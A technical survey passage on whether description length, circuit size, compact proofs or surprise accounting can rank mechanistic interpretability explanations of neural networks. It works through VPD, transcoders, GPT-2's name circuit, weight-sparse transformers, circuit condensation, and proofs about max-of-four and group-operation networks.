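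The longer list can make the total message shorter if the message also has to cover what happens under ablation. Under the worst ablation, encoding "her" takes at least 11 bits with the six subcomponents and 1.2 bits with the 150. That saving of at least 9.8 bits would offset the 144 additional names after about 195 such tests, if the others gave similar results. The additional names are hard to justify for a single sentence, but many sentences share them.

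An explanation of the network, rather than just of the word "her", should also reproduce the network's probability of 0.586, but neither explanation does. Bushnaq and colleagues treat it as a warning sign that small explanations often outperform the model they explain, yet their own larger explanation raises the probability to 1.000 when the rest of the network is absent. The training objective for both searches rewarded a high probability for "her" rather than agreement with the model. Even the 150 parts are not a complete account, since the adversary still lowers the probability to 0.443. They reason that all 150 probably play some role, because the search would otherwise have dropped them, which is plausible, but gradient-based searches can also leave unnecessary parts in place.

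The second example is harder to dismiss. After "< u , v", the model predicts a closing ">" with a probability of 0.547. Removing the output of the second layer's attention at "v" from the complete model lowers this to 0.015, so that layer is clearly involved. In the explanation with 158 subcomponents, the same removal lowers the probability to 0.021 under adversarial ablation. When the importances alone serve as multipliers, the removal leaves the probability near 1.000, so the layer looks unnecessary.

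In *Linkpost Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, its announcement of the work, the team concludes that the result casts some doubt on whether subnetworks found in other research are faithful. The paper extends this doubt to any method that selects small subnetworks by masking without an adversary.

Even the larger explanation only lists subcomponents, with arrows showing how strongly one influences another, and nobody could use it to compute the model's output without the model itself. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that a short description of the weights in use is only a stand-in for a short description of the computation, and that they have no general way to measure how simple a subcomponent's computation is.

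### Comparing VPD with transcoders

Transcoders offer another short account of the same neuron layers, so the team compared how much the model's loss rises when each method replaces all four layers at once. They used ordinary per-layer transcoders and cross-layer transcoders, whose features can write to several layers. But an active unit isn't the same thing in the two methods. In this model, a per-layer feature has 1,536 numbers, and a VPD subcomponent of a neuron layer has 3,840. The team therefore counted in three ways:

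- active features, or active subcomponents per weight matrix;
- active units per rebuilt layer, allowing for the two weight matrices in each layer and for cross-layer features that write to several layers;
- the total number of parameters in the active units.

VPD raised the loss less than the transcoders did for a given sparsity on all three counts. However, Bushnaq and colleagues had trained VPD to preserve the model's final output, and the transcoders to reproduce each layer's activations. When they retrained the transcoders to preserve the output, VPD's advantage disappeared. The best per-layer transcoders with 16 active features raised the loss by about 0.23, compared with about 0.42 for VPD.

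These transcoders did well only under the conditions they were trained in. Some were trained on the original model's activations, and others on activations that already contained errors from earlier transcoders. Swapping the conditions made the rise in loss 3 to 20 times larger. For example, loss rose by 2.9 to 3.5 when the first kind received activations with errors. With VPD, the rise stayed between 0.32 and 0.42 in both settings, and also when VPD replaced only one layer at a time.

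The likely reason is that a transcoder trained on faulty inputs learns to correct the faults, which the original layer never does. A sparsity count doesn't penalize the transcoder for this added computation. The comparison therefore doesn't support the claim that VPD's accounts are shorter for the same accuracy, but it gives decent support to the claim that they are more faithful.

### More capacity, the same number of pieces

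The SPD paper by Bushnaq and colleagues presented parameter decomposition as a possible solution to feature splitting. The VPD paper tests this on a language model by training the decomposition with half, one, two and four times the number of subcomponents in the main run. It counts a subcomponent as live if it was active at least once per million tokens, a different cutoff from the one behind the figure of 9,972. Every run had between about 6,500 and 7,000 live subcomponents, and sparsity and accuracy hardly changed. By contrast, nearly every transcoder feature was in use, whether the dictionary had 4,000 features or 32,000.

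SPD had broken one matrix into too many pieces when the penalty on importances was too high. The team also reports that most of this splitting vanished after they stopped SPD from using slightly negative multipliers. This weakens the earlier evidence about splitting, because the splitting came largely from a detail of the training.

As a further check, the team compared the directions in which units write. Of the features in a 4,000-feature transcoder, 57% had more than one close match (a cosine similarity above 0.5) in the 32,000-feature version. Only 2.7% of the subcomponents in the smallest VPD run had more than one match in the largest. This second figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because VPD's subcomponents match poorly from run to run in any case. Across different random starting points, the average similarity between a subcomponent and its best match was:

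| Method | Average best match |
|---|---|
| VPD, directions written | 0.48 |
| VPD, directions read | 0.52 |
| VPD, whole rank-one matrices | 0.28 |
| Per-layer transcoders trained on the output | 0.44 |
| Transcoders trained on each layer's activations | 0.81 |

A subcomponent with no close match can't have two close matches. The stable count is still good evidence that VPD doesn't keep dividing mechanisms as its capacity grows, but two runs can produce the same number of pieces without producing the same pieces. Bushnaq and colleagues are unsure how much weight to give this. They think a network may have a whole space of equally good decompositions instead of one true set of mechanisms.

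### Grouping subcomponents by description length

SPD left the grouping of subcomponents into full components to a later step, and VPD supplies one. For k groups, it minimises

Σ sᵢ (log₂ k + α rᵢ),

where sᵢ is the number of positions at which group i matters and rᵢ is its total rank. A group matters whenever any of its members does. The procedure starts with every subcomponent on its own and keeps merging pairs, usually choosing one of the merges that save the most. It then goes back to the point at which merging stopped shortening the description.

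This is APD's formula summed over a dataset, but α no longer means the number of bits in an attribution. Bushnaq and colleagues imagine two kinds of receiver. One has the full list of components and needs only the names of the active ones at each position, at log₂ k bits each. The other gets an explanation of a single position and has to read the components themselves, whose length grows with their rank. α is the weight given to the second receiver's effort.

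For two rank-one components that matter equally often, the threshold for merging is the same as in APD. With 9,972 components, α = 1 merges a pair if one matters in more than 13% of the cases where the other does, and α = 8 requires 55%. The team didn't tune α carefully and rarely used the groups, since most subcomponents made sense individually. The method can also group only subcomponents that matter at the same position, so it can't join parts of a mechanism that act on different words.

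Grouping after training may also make the accounts longer than necessary. The adversary can remove one half of a rank-two mechanism and keep the other, even though both would only be shrunk together in a test of the finished component. If the halves cancel each other's side effects, both must count as important. Grouping during training would allow a shorter account that still passed a test suited to its components.

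### Editing the model with its subcomponents

If subcomponents are real parts of the model, changing one should have a predictable effect. Bushnaq and colleagues altered what one emoticon-related subcomponent writes so that the model would complete emoticons as surprised faces. The edit worked, with limited side effects. A standard fine-tuning method trained on 10 examples disturbed the neighbouring text less than the manual edit did, but disturbed other text more. With 947 examples, it disturbed both less. The researchers chose this task because the model seemed to have a few subcomponents devoted to emoticons, so it is a favourable case.

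*Exploration Fine Tuning with Parameter Decomposition*, a hackathon project, used the same model and the same decomposition. Fine-tuning improved immediately when restricted to the one subcomponent whose description mentioned only German. The project presents this as a sanity check on whether the subcomponents capture real structure, and it is modest evidence that they do. Because the project reused the original decomposition, it can't show whether a second run of VPD would find the same subcomponent for German.

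## Can circuits be ranked by their size?

Most researchers who study circuits count a circuit's attention heads, neurons or the edges between them, and treat a circuit with fewer parts as the simpler explanation. This ranking agrees with a ranking by description length only if every part takes about the same number of bits to describe.

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-known example, a circuit in GPT-2 small. This model has 12 layers of 12 attention heads, which are units that copy information from one token to another. The team studied unfinished sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", where the model nearly always prefers "Mary" to "John" as the next word. In their explanation, some heads detect the repeated name, others steer attention away from it, and a third group copies the remaining name to the output.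 The circuit contains 26 of the 144 heads, in seven classes.

To run a circuit by itself, the team replaced the output of every other head with its average over similar sentences that mention three unrelated names. They measured performance by F, the average gap between the model's scores for the right and the wrong name. If M is the whole model, C the circuit, and C∖K the circuit without a set of heads K, their three criteria are:

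- *Faithfulness*: |F(M) − F(C)| is small.
- *Completeness*: |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| is small for every set K of heads in the circuit, so the circuit and the model react alike to the same removal.
- *Minimality*: for every head v in the circuit, there is some set K of other circuit heads such that removing v as well as K changes F noticeably.

The whole model has an F of 3.56, and the circuit's F is 0.46, or 13%, lower. Every head passed the minimality test with a change of at least 1% of the model's score.

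A circuit can be minimal in this sense without being the smallest that works. Suppose a model contains two identical copies of a mechanism and needs only one. Either copy alone is faithful, but it isn't complete, because removing it from the model leaves the other copy working. The two copies together are complete, and they are also minimal, since each one matters once the other is gone. GPT-2 has this kind of redundancy. When Wang and colleagues removed the three main heads that copy the name, F fell by only 5% because other heads took over. Their circuit therefore includes eight backup heads.

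The team also tested a naive circuit of 13 heads, without the backups. It is smaller than the 26-head circuit and more faithful, falling short of the model by only 0.1. But it did worse when the team removed random sets of heads, or a whole class at a time. Similarly, the six-subcomponent account of "her" fitted well until an adversary interfered with the rest of the model. The case for the 26 heads is not complete either. When the team searched for the most damaging sets of heads to remove, the circuit and the model differed by up to 3.09, and the naive circuit did about equally badly.

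### The bits needed to name a circuit

Specifying which 26 of the 144 heads are in a circuit takes log₂ C(144, 26), or about 95 bits. Specifying the naive circuit takes about 60. In a two-part code for the original sentences alone, the naive circuit would probably give the shorter total, because it takes fewer bits to specify and seems to leave less error. The 26-head circuit can make up for its 35 extra bits only if the data also include the results of removing parts of the model.

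A more exact message would also state the token position at which each head acts. Wang and colleagues report that their circuit contains 1.1% of all pairs of heads and token positions, which implies about 2,400 pairs in total. Specifying 26 of them takes about 200 bits.

But the number of bits needed to name a circuit is a poor measure of its simplicity. Naming 118 of the 144 heads also takes 95 bits, because it amounts to naming the 26 to leave out. Naming the whole network takes no bits, since there is only one way to keep every head. The whole network also reproduces its own behaviour perfectly, so a code that counted only the bits for names would always rank it above any circuit. Counting heads avoids this because it ranks the whole network last.

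Describing what the heads do takes far more bits. Each head in GPT-2 small has four matrices of 768 × 64 weights, so the 26 heads contain about 5.1 million numbers, or 36 million bits at 7 bits each. A description in words is much shorter. Assigning each head to one of the seven classes takes 73 bits, and the sender then needs only one definition per class. This saving depends on the heads in a class being alike. Of the eight backup heads, only four closely resemble the main name-copying heads. Two copy both names equally and the other two mostly copy the wrong one, so a correct description would have to include these differences. A circuit of ten heads that all do the same job can therefore have a much shorter description than a circuit of ten heads that do different jobs.

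### Networks trained to have small circuits

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) limited the size of circuits during training instead of searching for small circuits in an ordinary network. They trained transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step, leaving about one weight in 1,000 in the sparsest models. Each neuron can then read from and write to only a few places.

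They wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model has to choose between two continuations, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of nodes (neurons and similarly small units) that could do the task to a fixed accuracy with all other nodes held at their average values. They measured a circuit's size by its number of edges, which are the nonzero weights between its nodes. When a sparse and a dense model predicted code equally well, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller. Removing only the circuit severely damaged performance on the task, so the circuits are necessary as well as sufficient.

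Gao and colleagues describe circuit size as only a proxy for interpretability, and two of the circuits they studied by hand show why. The circuit that closes strings has 9 edges out of the 41 in its four main components, and picking out those 9 takes log₂ C(41, 9), or about 28 bits. The circuit that closes nested lists has only 4 edges in its simplified form, but picking them out of the 283 edges of its channels also takes about 28 bits. To simplify this circuit, the researchers also left out 59 channels and neurons with another 1,217 edges, after rescaling two values to compensate. Picking 4 edges out of all 1,500 takes about 38 bits, so the smaller circuit has the longer description, even without counting the two rescaling factors.

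The strength of a signal can also carry information. In the list-closing circuit, a single channel represents the nesting depth by how strongly it is active, so a description of the circuit has to specify which strengths correspond to which depths. Gao and colleagues tested how much strengths matter by allowing each node in a circuit only two values. Performance under this restriction was noisy but generally better in networks with more nonzero weights, whereas circuits were smaller in networks with fewer. Counting the bits in the strengths as well as the edges might therefore lead us to choose a less sparse network than counting edges alone would.

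A circuit's edge count can also fall while the description of the whole network gets longer. Widening the network while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same gave smaller circuits. But when a nonzero weight has four times as many possible positions, specifying its position takes about two more bits. Gao and colleagues mention this increase in a footnote to explain why the wider networks are also more capable.

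None of these counts measures whether an explanation predicts anything new. The list-closing circuit averages a signal over all preceding tokens, so the team predicted that a long list would dilute the signal and make the model forget the nesting. The complete model did fail on long lists, as did dense models of similar ability. This successful prediction is better evidence for the explanation than the circuit's small size of 4 edges.

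Describing a circuit also takes fewer bits if each edge has a short explanation. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse transformers can be interpreted individually, unlike the weights of dense models. However, Gao and colleagues estimate that weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same ability, and do not expect them to reach the frontier.

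### Retraining a model to concentrate a behaviour

Senthil Kumar (2026), in *Circuit Condensation*, starts from an ordinary model and retrains it so that one behaviour depends on fewer edges. Here an edge connects a head or a layer of neurons to a later layer or to the output. The method repeats four steps:

1. It estimates how much each remaining edge matters.
2. It closes the weakest 30%. A closed edge carries the activation from a matched prompt with a different right answer.
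3. It trains a small *adapter*, a low-rank addition to the weights, until the remaining edges reproduce the original model's output probabilities.
4. It keeps the cut if accuracy stays within 5 percentage points of the full model's and perplexity on other text rises by at most 5%. Otherwise it restores the previous state and tries a smaller cut.

Senthil Kumar applied the method to four behaviours, including Wang and colleagues' name task, in eight models with up to 4 billion parameters. In 30 of the 32 combinations, the condensed circuit was smaller than the best circuit that standard search methods found in the unmodified model, by a factor of 8.1 on average. The same procedure without retraining gave larger circuits in 29 of the 32, so most of the reduction comes from changing the weights. The reduction averaged about 18-fold on the name task and on repeating a word pair from earlier in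 the text, but only 2.7-fold on completing Python function documentation. In one model, the circuit for that last task had 1,877 edges after condensation and 798 without it.

Senthil Kumar values small circuits because they are easier to test, which differs from the MDL reason. A circuit with 13 edges has 2¹³, or 8,192, subsets, and a computer can test them all to see whether a smaller circuit would work. A circuit with 400 edges has 2⁴⁰⁰, or about 10¹²⁰, subsets, which is too many to test. Nineteen of the condensed circuits were small enough for the exhaustive test. Eleven had no smaller subset that worked, and the other eight did. In the worst case, the method had kept 12 edges where 3 were enough. Senthil Kumar also removed edges in pairs, and every circuit tested this way had pairs whose joint effect differed from the sum of their separate effects. A list of edges with one effect each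 would therefore be an incomplete description, even if it were short.

The gain from condensation is less clear in bits. GPT-2 small has 2,041 edges when divided this way, so naming 13 of them takes about 110 bits and naming 400 takes about 1,450. But a receiver who has the original model also needs the adapter to run the condensed circuit. A rank-16 adapter adds 24,576 numbers for each 768 × 768 weight matrix it changes, or about 172,000 bits at 7 bits each. Senthil Kumar acknowledges that the edge count leaves out the adapter and the computation inside each head and layer.

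### Whether a retrained circuit explains the original model

The adapter has to reproduce the original model's outputs, but it can do so through a different mechanism, so Senthil Kumar compared the two models in several ways. On unseen prompts, the condensed circuit typically chose the same answer as the original model 96.5% of the time. In 10 of the 11 settings where the comparison was possible, it also predicted which prompts the original model would get wrong better than an equally large circuit from the original model did. The larger circuits that a standard search found in the original model usually contained all of the condensed circuit's edges, so the retraining mostly concentrated the behaviour on edges that already mattered.

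The name task allows a closer comparison because Wang and colleagues had already worked out what the heads do. Condensation left 24 heads, 17 of which belong to the published circuit, including all three main name-copying heads. A standard search in the unmodified model needed 61 heads for the same accuracy, and 36 of those have no published role. But condensation dropped three of the eight backup heads, which are real parts of GPT-2, and the completeness criterion is meant to catch such omissions. Senthil Kumar therefore presents the result as a sufficient part of the published mechanism, not a reconstruction of it.

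Another test suggests that retraining also brings the computation closer to the published algorithm. According to Wang and colleagues' explanation, changing which name certain heads suppress should change the answer. When Senthil Kumar made this change through the same edges in each model, the answer changed as predicted in 93% of cases in the condensed circuit, but in only 64.5% in the original model, which the algorithm is supposed to describe. Part of the difference may come from other routes that remain open in the original, but then an account of the original should include those routes. Condensed circuits are good evidence about which edges are enough for a behaviour, but much weaker evidence about everything the original model does to produce it.

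Gao and colleagues face a larger gap because their sparse models are separate networks. To connect one to an existing dense model, they trained the two together with *bridges*, which translate each model's activations into the other's at every layer. They then changed the sparse model's readable channel for quotation mark type and translated the change into the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A similar change, meant to make it end a line with a colon, had a weaker effect. The team picked both channels by hand and calls the results preliminary.

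### Searching for the smallest circuit

The published size of a circuit depends on how well someone searched for it. Senthil Kumar compared several methods of ranking edges, all applied to the same unmodified models and behaviours:

| How the search ranked the edges | Average size compared with the condensed circuit |
|---|---|
| At random | 103 times as large |
| One gradient estimate per edge (EAP) | 18.4 times |
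| Gradients averaged along a path (EAP-IG) | 8.1 times |

The second and third rows differ by a factor of more than two although the models are the same. Comparing two networks by circuit size is therefore risky unless the search works equally well on both. This also applies to the 16-fold difference between dense and sparse models, because the pruning method may miss more of the small circuits in a dense network. Condensation doesn't reliably find the smallest circuit either. A method that trained the adapter and the choice of edges together failed to give a usable circuit in 20 of the 32 combinations, but in 5 of the other 12 it gave a smaller circuit than condensation did.

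Even the exhaustive tests cover only subsets of a circuit's own edges, so they can't rule out a smaller circuit elsewhere in the model. GPT-2's 2,041 edges include more than 10³³ possible circuits of 13 edges, far too many to run. A cleverer algorithm might not need to run them all, so this number doesn't prove that the problem is hard. Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham studied how hard it is, using computational complexity theory. Méloux and colleagues cite their work for the claim that listing every circuit in a complex model is computationally intractable. They also take this hardness as a sign that mechanistic interpretability may have fundamental limits, with the evidence never narrowing to one explanation. In practice, researchers use approximate searches, so the sizes they report are upper limits on the size of the smallest circuit.

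### Ties for the smallest circuit

Even if someone could find the smallest circuit that works, there might be several of that size. In the XOR network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, a circuit that runs through two neurons of the first layer and one of the second has seven edges, and there are nine ways to choose those neurons. Which of the nine compute XOR depends on the trained weights, but any two that do have the same number of edges and take the same number of bits to name. A code could break the tie by giving one neuron a shorter name than another, but we would learn nothing about the network from that.

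Picking one circuit also doesn't determine what its neurons compute. The hundreds of gate readings per circuit in the XOR network are an undercount, because Méloux and colleagues considered only gates that belong to a single neuron. Readings of the same circuit all have the same circuit size, so size can't rank them. The length of the logical formula could be used instead, but the shortest formula depends on which gates the description language provides. The team found 56 formulas for XOR that fit the network's depth and use only AND, OR and negation, and which of these is shortest also depends on that choice.

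The problem also occurs outside logic gates. Méloux and colleagues trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and examined its last few layers, which had only three neurons each. They found 3,209 circuits in this part that reproduced its output. Any working circuit in the earlier layers could connect to each of them, so if the complete network has a working circuit, it has at least 3,209.

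A circuit that is smaller than its rivals by a single edge ranks first, but the margin means little. In GPT-2's graph of 2,041 edges, naming 14 edges takes 7.2 bits more than naming 13, so the odds favour the smaller circuit by about 145 to 1. Qwen3-4B, the largest graph that Senthil Kumar used, has 43,993 edges, and the same one-edge difference gives odds of about 3,100 to 1. These odds depend on how many edges the model has, not on how the two circuits work. The larger circuit can reverse them by predicting better. If it saves a hundredth of a bit on each prompt, it makes up for its extra edge after about 720 prompts in GPT-2 and 1,160 in Qwen3-4B.

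## Can the length of a proof, or the surprise left over, rank explanations?

Two proposals from 2024 score an explanation by what it lets someone work out about the network's behaviour, which the number of edges in a circuit doesn't measure. *Compact proofs* measure how strong a guarantee about the network the explanation supports, and how much computation it takes to establish that guarantee. *Surprise accounting* measures how surprising the network's behaviour remains to someone who accepts the explanation.

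### Turning an explanation into a proof

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) uses explanations to prove lower bounds on a network's accuracy, such as "this network gives the right answer on at least 95% of inputs". The simplest proof runs the network on every input, which gives the exact accuracy but takes far too long if there are many possible inputs. A bound of 0% needs no computation but is useless. A good explanation should allow a short proof of a bound close to the true accuracy.

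Each proof consists of a general argument that a program never overestimates the accuracy of any network with a given architecture, and a record of running that program on one network's weights. The record is much longer than the argument, so Gross and colleagues ignore the argument and measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations (FLOPs) the program performs. Where the explanation doesn't account for part of the computation, the proof has to assume that this part lowers accuracy as much as it could, which they call *pessimal ablation*. The adversarial ablation in VPD is similar, but it relies on a search that may miss the worst case, which pessimal ablation is guaranteed to cover.

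### Finding the largest of four numbers

The team trained 151 small transformers, from different random starting points, to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each has one layer with a single attention head and no neurons. Their average accuracy is 99.92%.

The explanation is that the head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to into the output. Raising a number by one multiplies its attention weight, relative to the others, by about 3.4. The order of the numbers hardly matters, and neither does the direct path, which carries the last number to the output without passing through the head.

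Without any explanation, a proof has to run the network on all 64⁴ sequences, or about 16.8 million. Knowing the network's architecture already removes most of this work. The head outputs a weighted average of what it reads, so if the network handles certain simpler sequences correctly, it also handles their mixtures. These contain at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. To cover the sequence 5, 20, 60, 31, for example, the proof checks sequences made from 60, 31 and either 5 or 20. Since the order hardly matters, the proof can also assume the worst order instead of trying every order. Gross and colleagues call this the cubic proof, because the computation it needs grows with the cube of the number of possible tokens.

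A subcubic proof, which takes less computation, also uses the claim that attention to a number increases with its size, whatever the last number is. It can then treat all numbers far enough below the largest as a single worst case. It also replaces the direct path's contribution with its worst value. An even more detailed proof uses the fact that the table of attention scores is almost rank one, with a largest singular value of about 7,800 and a second largest of about 13.

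The table gives averages over the 151 networks, with the numbers of operations and unexplained dimensions rounded to powers of two. *Unexplained dimensions* are the values that the proof has to compute from the network because the explanation doesn't supply them. For the brute-force proof, these are the 64 output scores for each of the 64⁴ inputs.

| Proof | Operations | Accuracy guaranteed | Unexplained dimensions |
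|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% | 2³⁰ |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 95.3% | 2¹⁴ |
| Subcubic | 2²¹ | 70.2% | 2¹³ |
| Subcubic, attention split into a low-rank part and a remainder | 2²² | 67.5% | 2¹² |
| The same, without multiplying out the attention matrices | 2²¹ | 31.6% | 2¹² |

Gross and colleagues compared 102 proof strategies: the brute-force proof, the cubic proof and 100 variants of the subcubic proof. Shorter proofs generally left fewer dimensions unexplained, which supports the idea that compact proofs require understanding. But they also gave looser bounds, so across all the strategies, more understanding went with worse guarantees. Within a single type of proof, the relationship reversed. Among proofs that treat the attention scores as rank one, the bound was tighter for networks whose scores were closer to rank one. In the group with the clearest trend, this closeness accounted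 for about 41% of the variation in the bound.

A proof's score also depends partly on its writer's skill. Suppose a proof needs the smallest possible value of f + g, and both depend on a number y. If f is 10 and g is 0 when y = 1, and f is 0 and g is 10 when y = 2, the sum is always 10. Minimising f and g separately gives 0, because it combines two cases that can't occur together. Averaging g over everything except y, and adding that average to f before minimising, avoids much of this loss. Without this trick, the subcubic bound falls from 70.2% to 34.9%, although the explanation of the network is the same.

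The strategies also worked for longer lists. For networks that find the largest of 20 numbers, the cubic proof took under two minutes to guarantee an accuracy of at least 88.4%, while brute force would have taken about 2¹⁴⁸ operations.

### Errors without structure

The looser bounds come mostly from small errors that the explanation doesn't cover. Attention scores are the product of four matrices. Gross and colleagues split each matrix into a clearly structured main part and a remainder that looks like noise. The product of the four remainders is small, but a short proof can't include that multiplication, so it has to bound the product indirectly.

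For one of the networks, the team calculated upper bounds on the difference between two errors in the same row of the score table. Raising a number by one adds about 7 to its score on this scale, so we can also express each bound as the equivalent increase in the number.

| Method of bounding the error | Largest difference | In steps |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply all four remainders and look | 1.85 | 0.3 |
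| Multiply three and bound the effect of the last | 5.67 | 0.8 |
| Multiply the largest singular values of the four | 43 | 6 |
| Bound the effect of each matrix in turn | 97 | 14 |
| Multiply the overall sizes (Frobenius norms) of the four | 2,732 | 390 |

With a bound of 14 steps, the proof can guarantee that the larger of two numbers gets more attention only if they differ by more than about 14. A bound of 390 steps guarantees nothing, since the numbers only go up to 63. When the team bounded each attention matrix in turn, the guaranteed accuracy for this network fell from 63.5% to 29.3%.

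The actual errors mostly cancel, but the explanation doesn't show why, so the proof has to assume that they add up. Gross and colleagues call these errors *structureless* and suspect that, in many networks, no short human-readable reason exists for why they don't compound from layer to layer. In that case, even a correct explanation of a deep network could give a useless bound. They suggest replacing worst-case guarantees with estimates of the typical case.

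### Rival explanations of the same networks

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, used compact proofs to compare published explanations that disagree about networks with one hidden layer. Each network receives two rearrangements of five objects and has to name the single rearrangement that has the same effect as doing both. Five objects can be rearranged in 120 ways, so there are 14,400 possible inputs.

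Bilal Chughtai, Lawrence Chan and Neel Nanda had proposed that such a network represents its two input rearrangements as matrices, multiplies them, and compares the result with every possible answer. Dashiell Stander and colleagues had argued instead that neurons respond to *cosets*, sets of related rearrangements such as all those that move the first object to the third place. In their account, when the right answer lies outside a neuron's set, the neuron raises the scores of all the answers outside it, and together the neurons rule out the wrong answers.

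Wu and colleagues found a structure that both explanations had missed. The matrices permute the vectors in a small set, which the team calls a *ρ-set*. In the main example, the set has five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions, and the network has at least one neuron for each of the 25 ordered pairs of these vectors. This arrangement makes the network treat all inputs alike, except for a relabelling of the answers.

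To score an explanation, the team wrote a program, called a verifier, that works in four steps:

1. It uses the explanation to build an idealised version of the network.
2. For each input, it calculates a lower bound on how far the idealised network's score for the right answer exceeds its best score for a wrong one.
3. It calculates an upper bound on how much the real network's scores could differ from the idealised ones in a way that favours a wrong answer.
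4. It counts the inputs for which the lead is larger than the possible difference.

The verifier must never report an accuracy higher than the true one, even if the explanation is false. An ideal ρ-set network treats all inputs alike, so its lead is the same for every input, and the verifier can calculate it by running the network once.

Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks and applied the verifiers to each:

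| Verifier | Average accuracy guaranteed | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 100% | 2.20 seconds |
| Cosets | 0% | not given |
| ρ-sets, all networks | 50.4% | 0.75 seconds |
| ρ-sets, the 55 networks that fit the explanation | 91.7% | not given separately |

The ρ-set bound averaged 50.4% because it was close to 100% for about half of the networks and 0% for most of the others. When the team examined the failures, they found that many of these networks lacked some of the required pairs of vectors or combined them inconsistently. The 91.7% figure excludes these networks, so it measures how well the explanation works where it applies. Compact proofs were useful here because the bounds of 0% led the team to networks they had not understood.

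The coset explanation's score of 0% doesn't show that it is false. All 100 networks had the property that Stander and colleagues described, but their description leaves open how strongly each neuron responds outside its set, so the verifier had to assume the worst. Wu and colleagues add that some assumptions in their coset verifier may have been more pessimistic than necessary. They also had an interest in the outcome, since they wrote the verifiers for both their own explanation and its rival. The matrix explanation had no verifier in these experiments. It treats the hidden layer's nonlinear step as a black box, and the team reports that it could not get useful bounds from the earlier explanations alone.

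The competing explanations also conflict less than they seem to. Wu and colleagues prove that a single neuron's response to one input has the ρ-set form exactly when it has both of the properties found earlier. They add an account of how the neurons fit together. The proof therefore ranks a more complete explanation above less complete ones, which is easier than choosing between two complete explanations that contradict each other.

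Still, the bounds separated explanations that a more common test couldn't. Stander and colleagues had supported the coset account by changing the network's internal values and observing the effect. Wu and colleagues made the same changes to a network for which the coset account can't be right, and the effects were in the same direction. The ρ-set account also explains why networks learn one type of four-dimensional matrix more often than another of the same size, which had puzzled Chughtai and his co-authors. The more common type needs a ρ-set of five vectors, and so 25 neurons, while the other needs ten vectors and 100 neurons.

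### Assuming no structure unless someone finds it

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on the theory of AI alignment, funded the work of Gross and colleagues but doubts that proofs will scale to large networks. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024) argues that a proof has to account for every possible interaction between parts of a network, even incidental ones, and that a lack of structure is very hard to prove. For example, nobody has proved that a tenth of the decimal digits of π are 0s, although almost everyone expects it.

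A *heuristic explanation* is a best estimate made on the assumption that there is no structure beyond what someone has pointed out. For π, this means treating the digits as random, which gives an estimate of one tenth. The estimate can change if someone points out a pattern, whereas further facts can't overturn a valid proof. Interpretability researchers already reason this way when they infer from the weights that one curve-detecting neuron feeds another, without first proving that no third neuron cancels the signal.

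While visiting ARC, Gabriel Wu wrote a heuristic explanation of the network that finds the largest of four numbers. It roughly follows the cubic proof but estimates the errors instead of bounding them, and its accuracy estimates are much closer to the true accuracy than the proofs' lower bounds. But unlike a proof's lower bound, an estimate can be too high. If a network contains a mechanism that nobody has noticed, a heuristic explanation can produce a confident but wrong estimate.

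### Counting surprise in a circuit of logic gates

Surprise accounting scores heuristic explanations in bits:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise of the behaviour given the explanation.

The surprise of the explanation measures how many coincidences it contains, and the surprise of the behaviour measures how unlikely the behaviour still is once we accept the explanation.

The Alignment Research Center illustrates this with a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates. The circuit has a top half and a bottom half, which receive the same eight inputs, and a final gate that combines their results. It looks random, but it outputs TRUE for all 256 possible inputs. Each new observation changes the count:

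| What the explanation points out | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise left | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also, the NOT gates in the two halves follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also, every AND in one half matches an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

With no explanation, each output is like a coin toss, so 256 TRUEs have a surprise of 256 bits. The final gate is an OR, which outputs TRUE three quarters of the time when its inputs are random, so knowing this reduces the surprise to 256 × log₂(4/3), or about 106 bits. Specifying that the gate is OR rather than AND adds one bit to the total.

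The two halves have 15 pairs of matching places where a NOT gate can appear. Next to the inputs, exactly one place in each pair has a NOT gate, and in later layers either both do or neither does. Stating this pattern takes 15 bits, one for each pair. Knowing it makes the two inputs of the final gate slightly more likely to differ, which raises the estimated chance of TRUE only to 78.1%, so on its own the pattern removes little surprise. Another seven bits are needed to state that the AND and OR gates are swapped between the halves. Together, these facts mean that the bottom half always computes the opposite of the top half, so one of the two must be TRUE and no surprise is left.

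The final gate shows how a heuristic explanation differs from a proof. If we know only that the gate is an OR, we can estimate heuristically that it outputs TRUE 75% of the time, but the best lower bound we can prove is 0%, because both halves might always output FALSE. Only the 23-bit explanation also works as a proof.

The 23 bits measure how special the circuit is among random circuits of the same shape, rather than describing the circuit itself. A random circuit of this shape takes 45 yes-or-no choices, 15 for the gate types and 30 for whether there is a NOT at each possible place. The explanation fixes 23 of them, and the other 22 can go either way without changing the output. Here we also know that no better explanation remains to be found, because the circuit's designer chose the top half at random and built the bottom half as its opposite. In general, ARC suggests comparing the total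 surprise with the amount of optimisation that went into producing the behaviour. If the two match, there is no reason to expect a shorter explanation.

By the same rule, a lookup table is a good enough explanation of a network that has memorised a list of facts if no other explanation has a lower total surprise. If the network also generalises, an explanation that takes this into account may have a lower total.

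### How the two compare with a two-part code

| | Two-part code | Compact proof | Surprise accounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis | The explanation, in bits | The proof, in operations | The structure that the explanation points out, in bits |
| Data | What the explanation leaves to state, in bits | The accuracy that the proof fails to guarantee | The remaining surprise of the behaviour, in bits |
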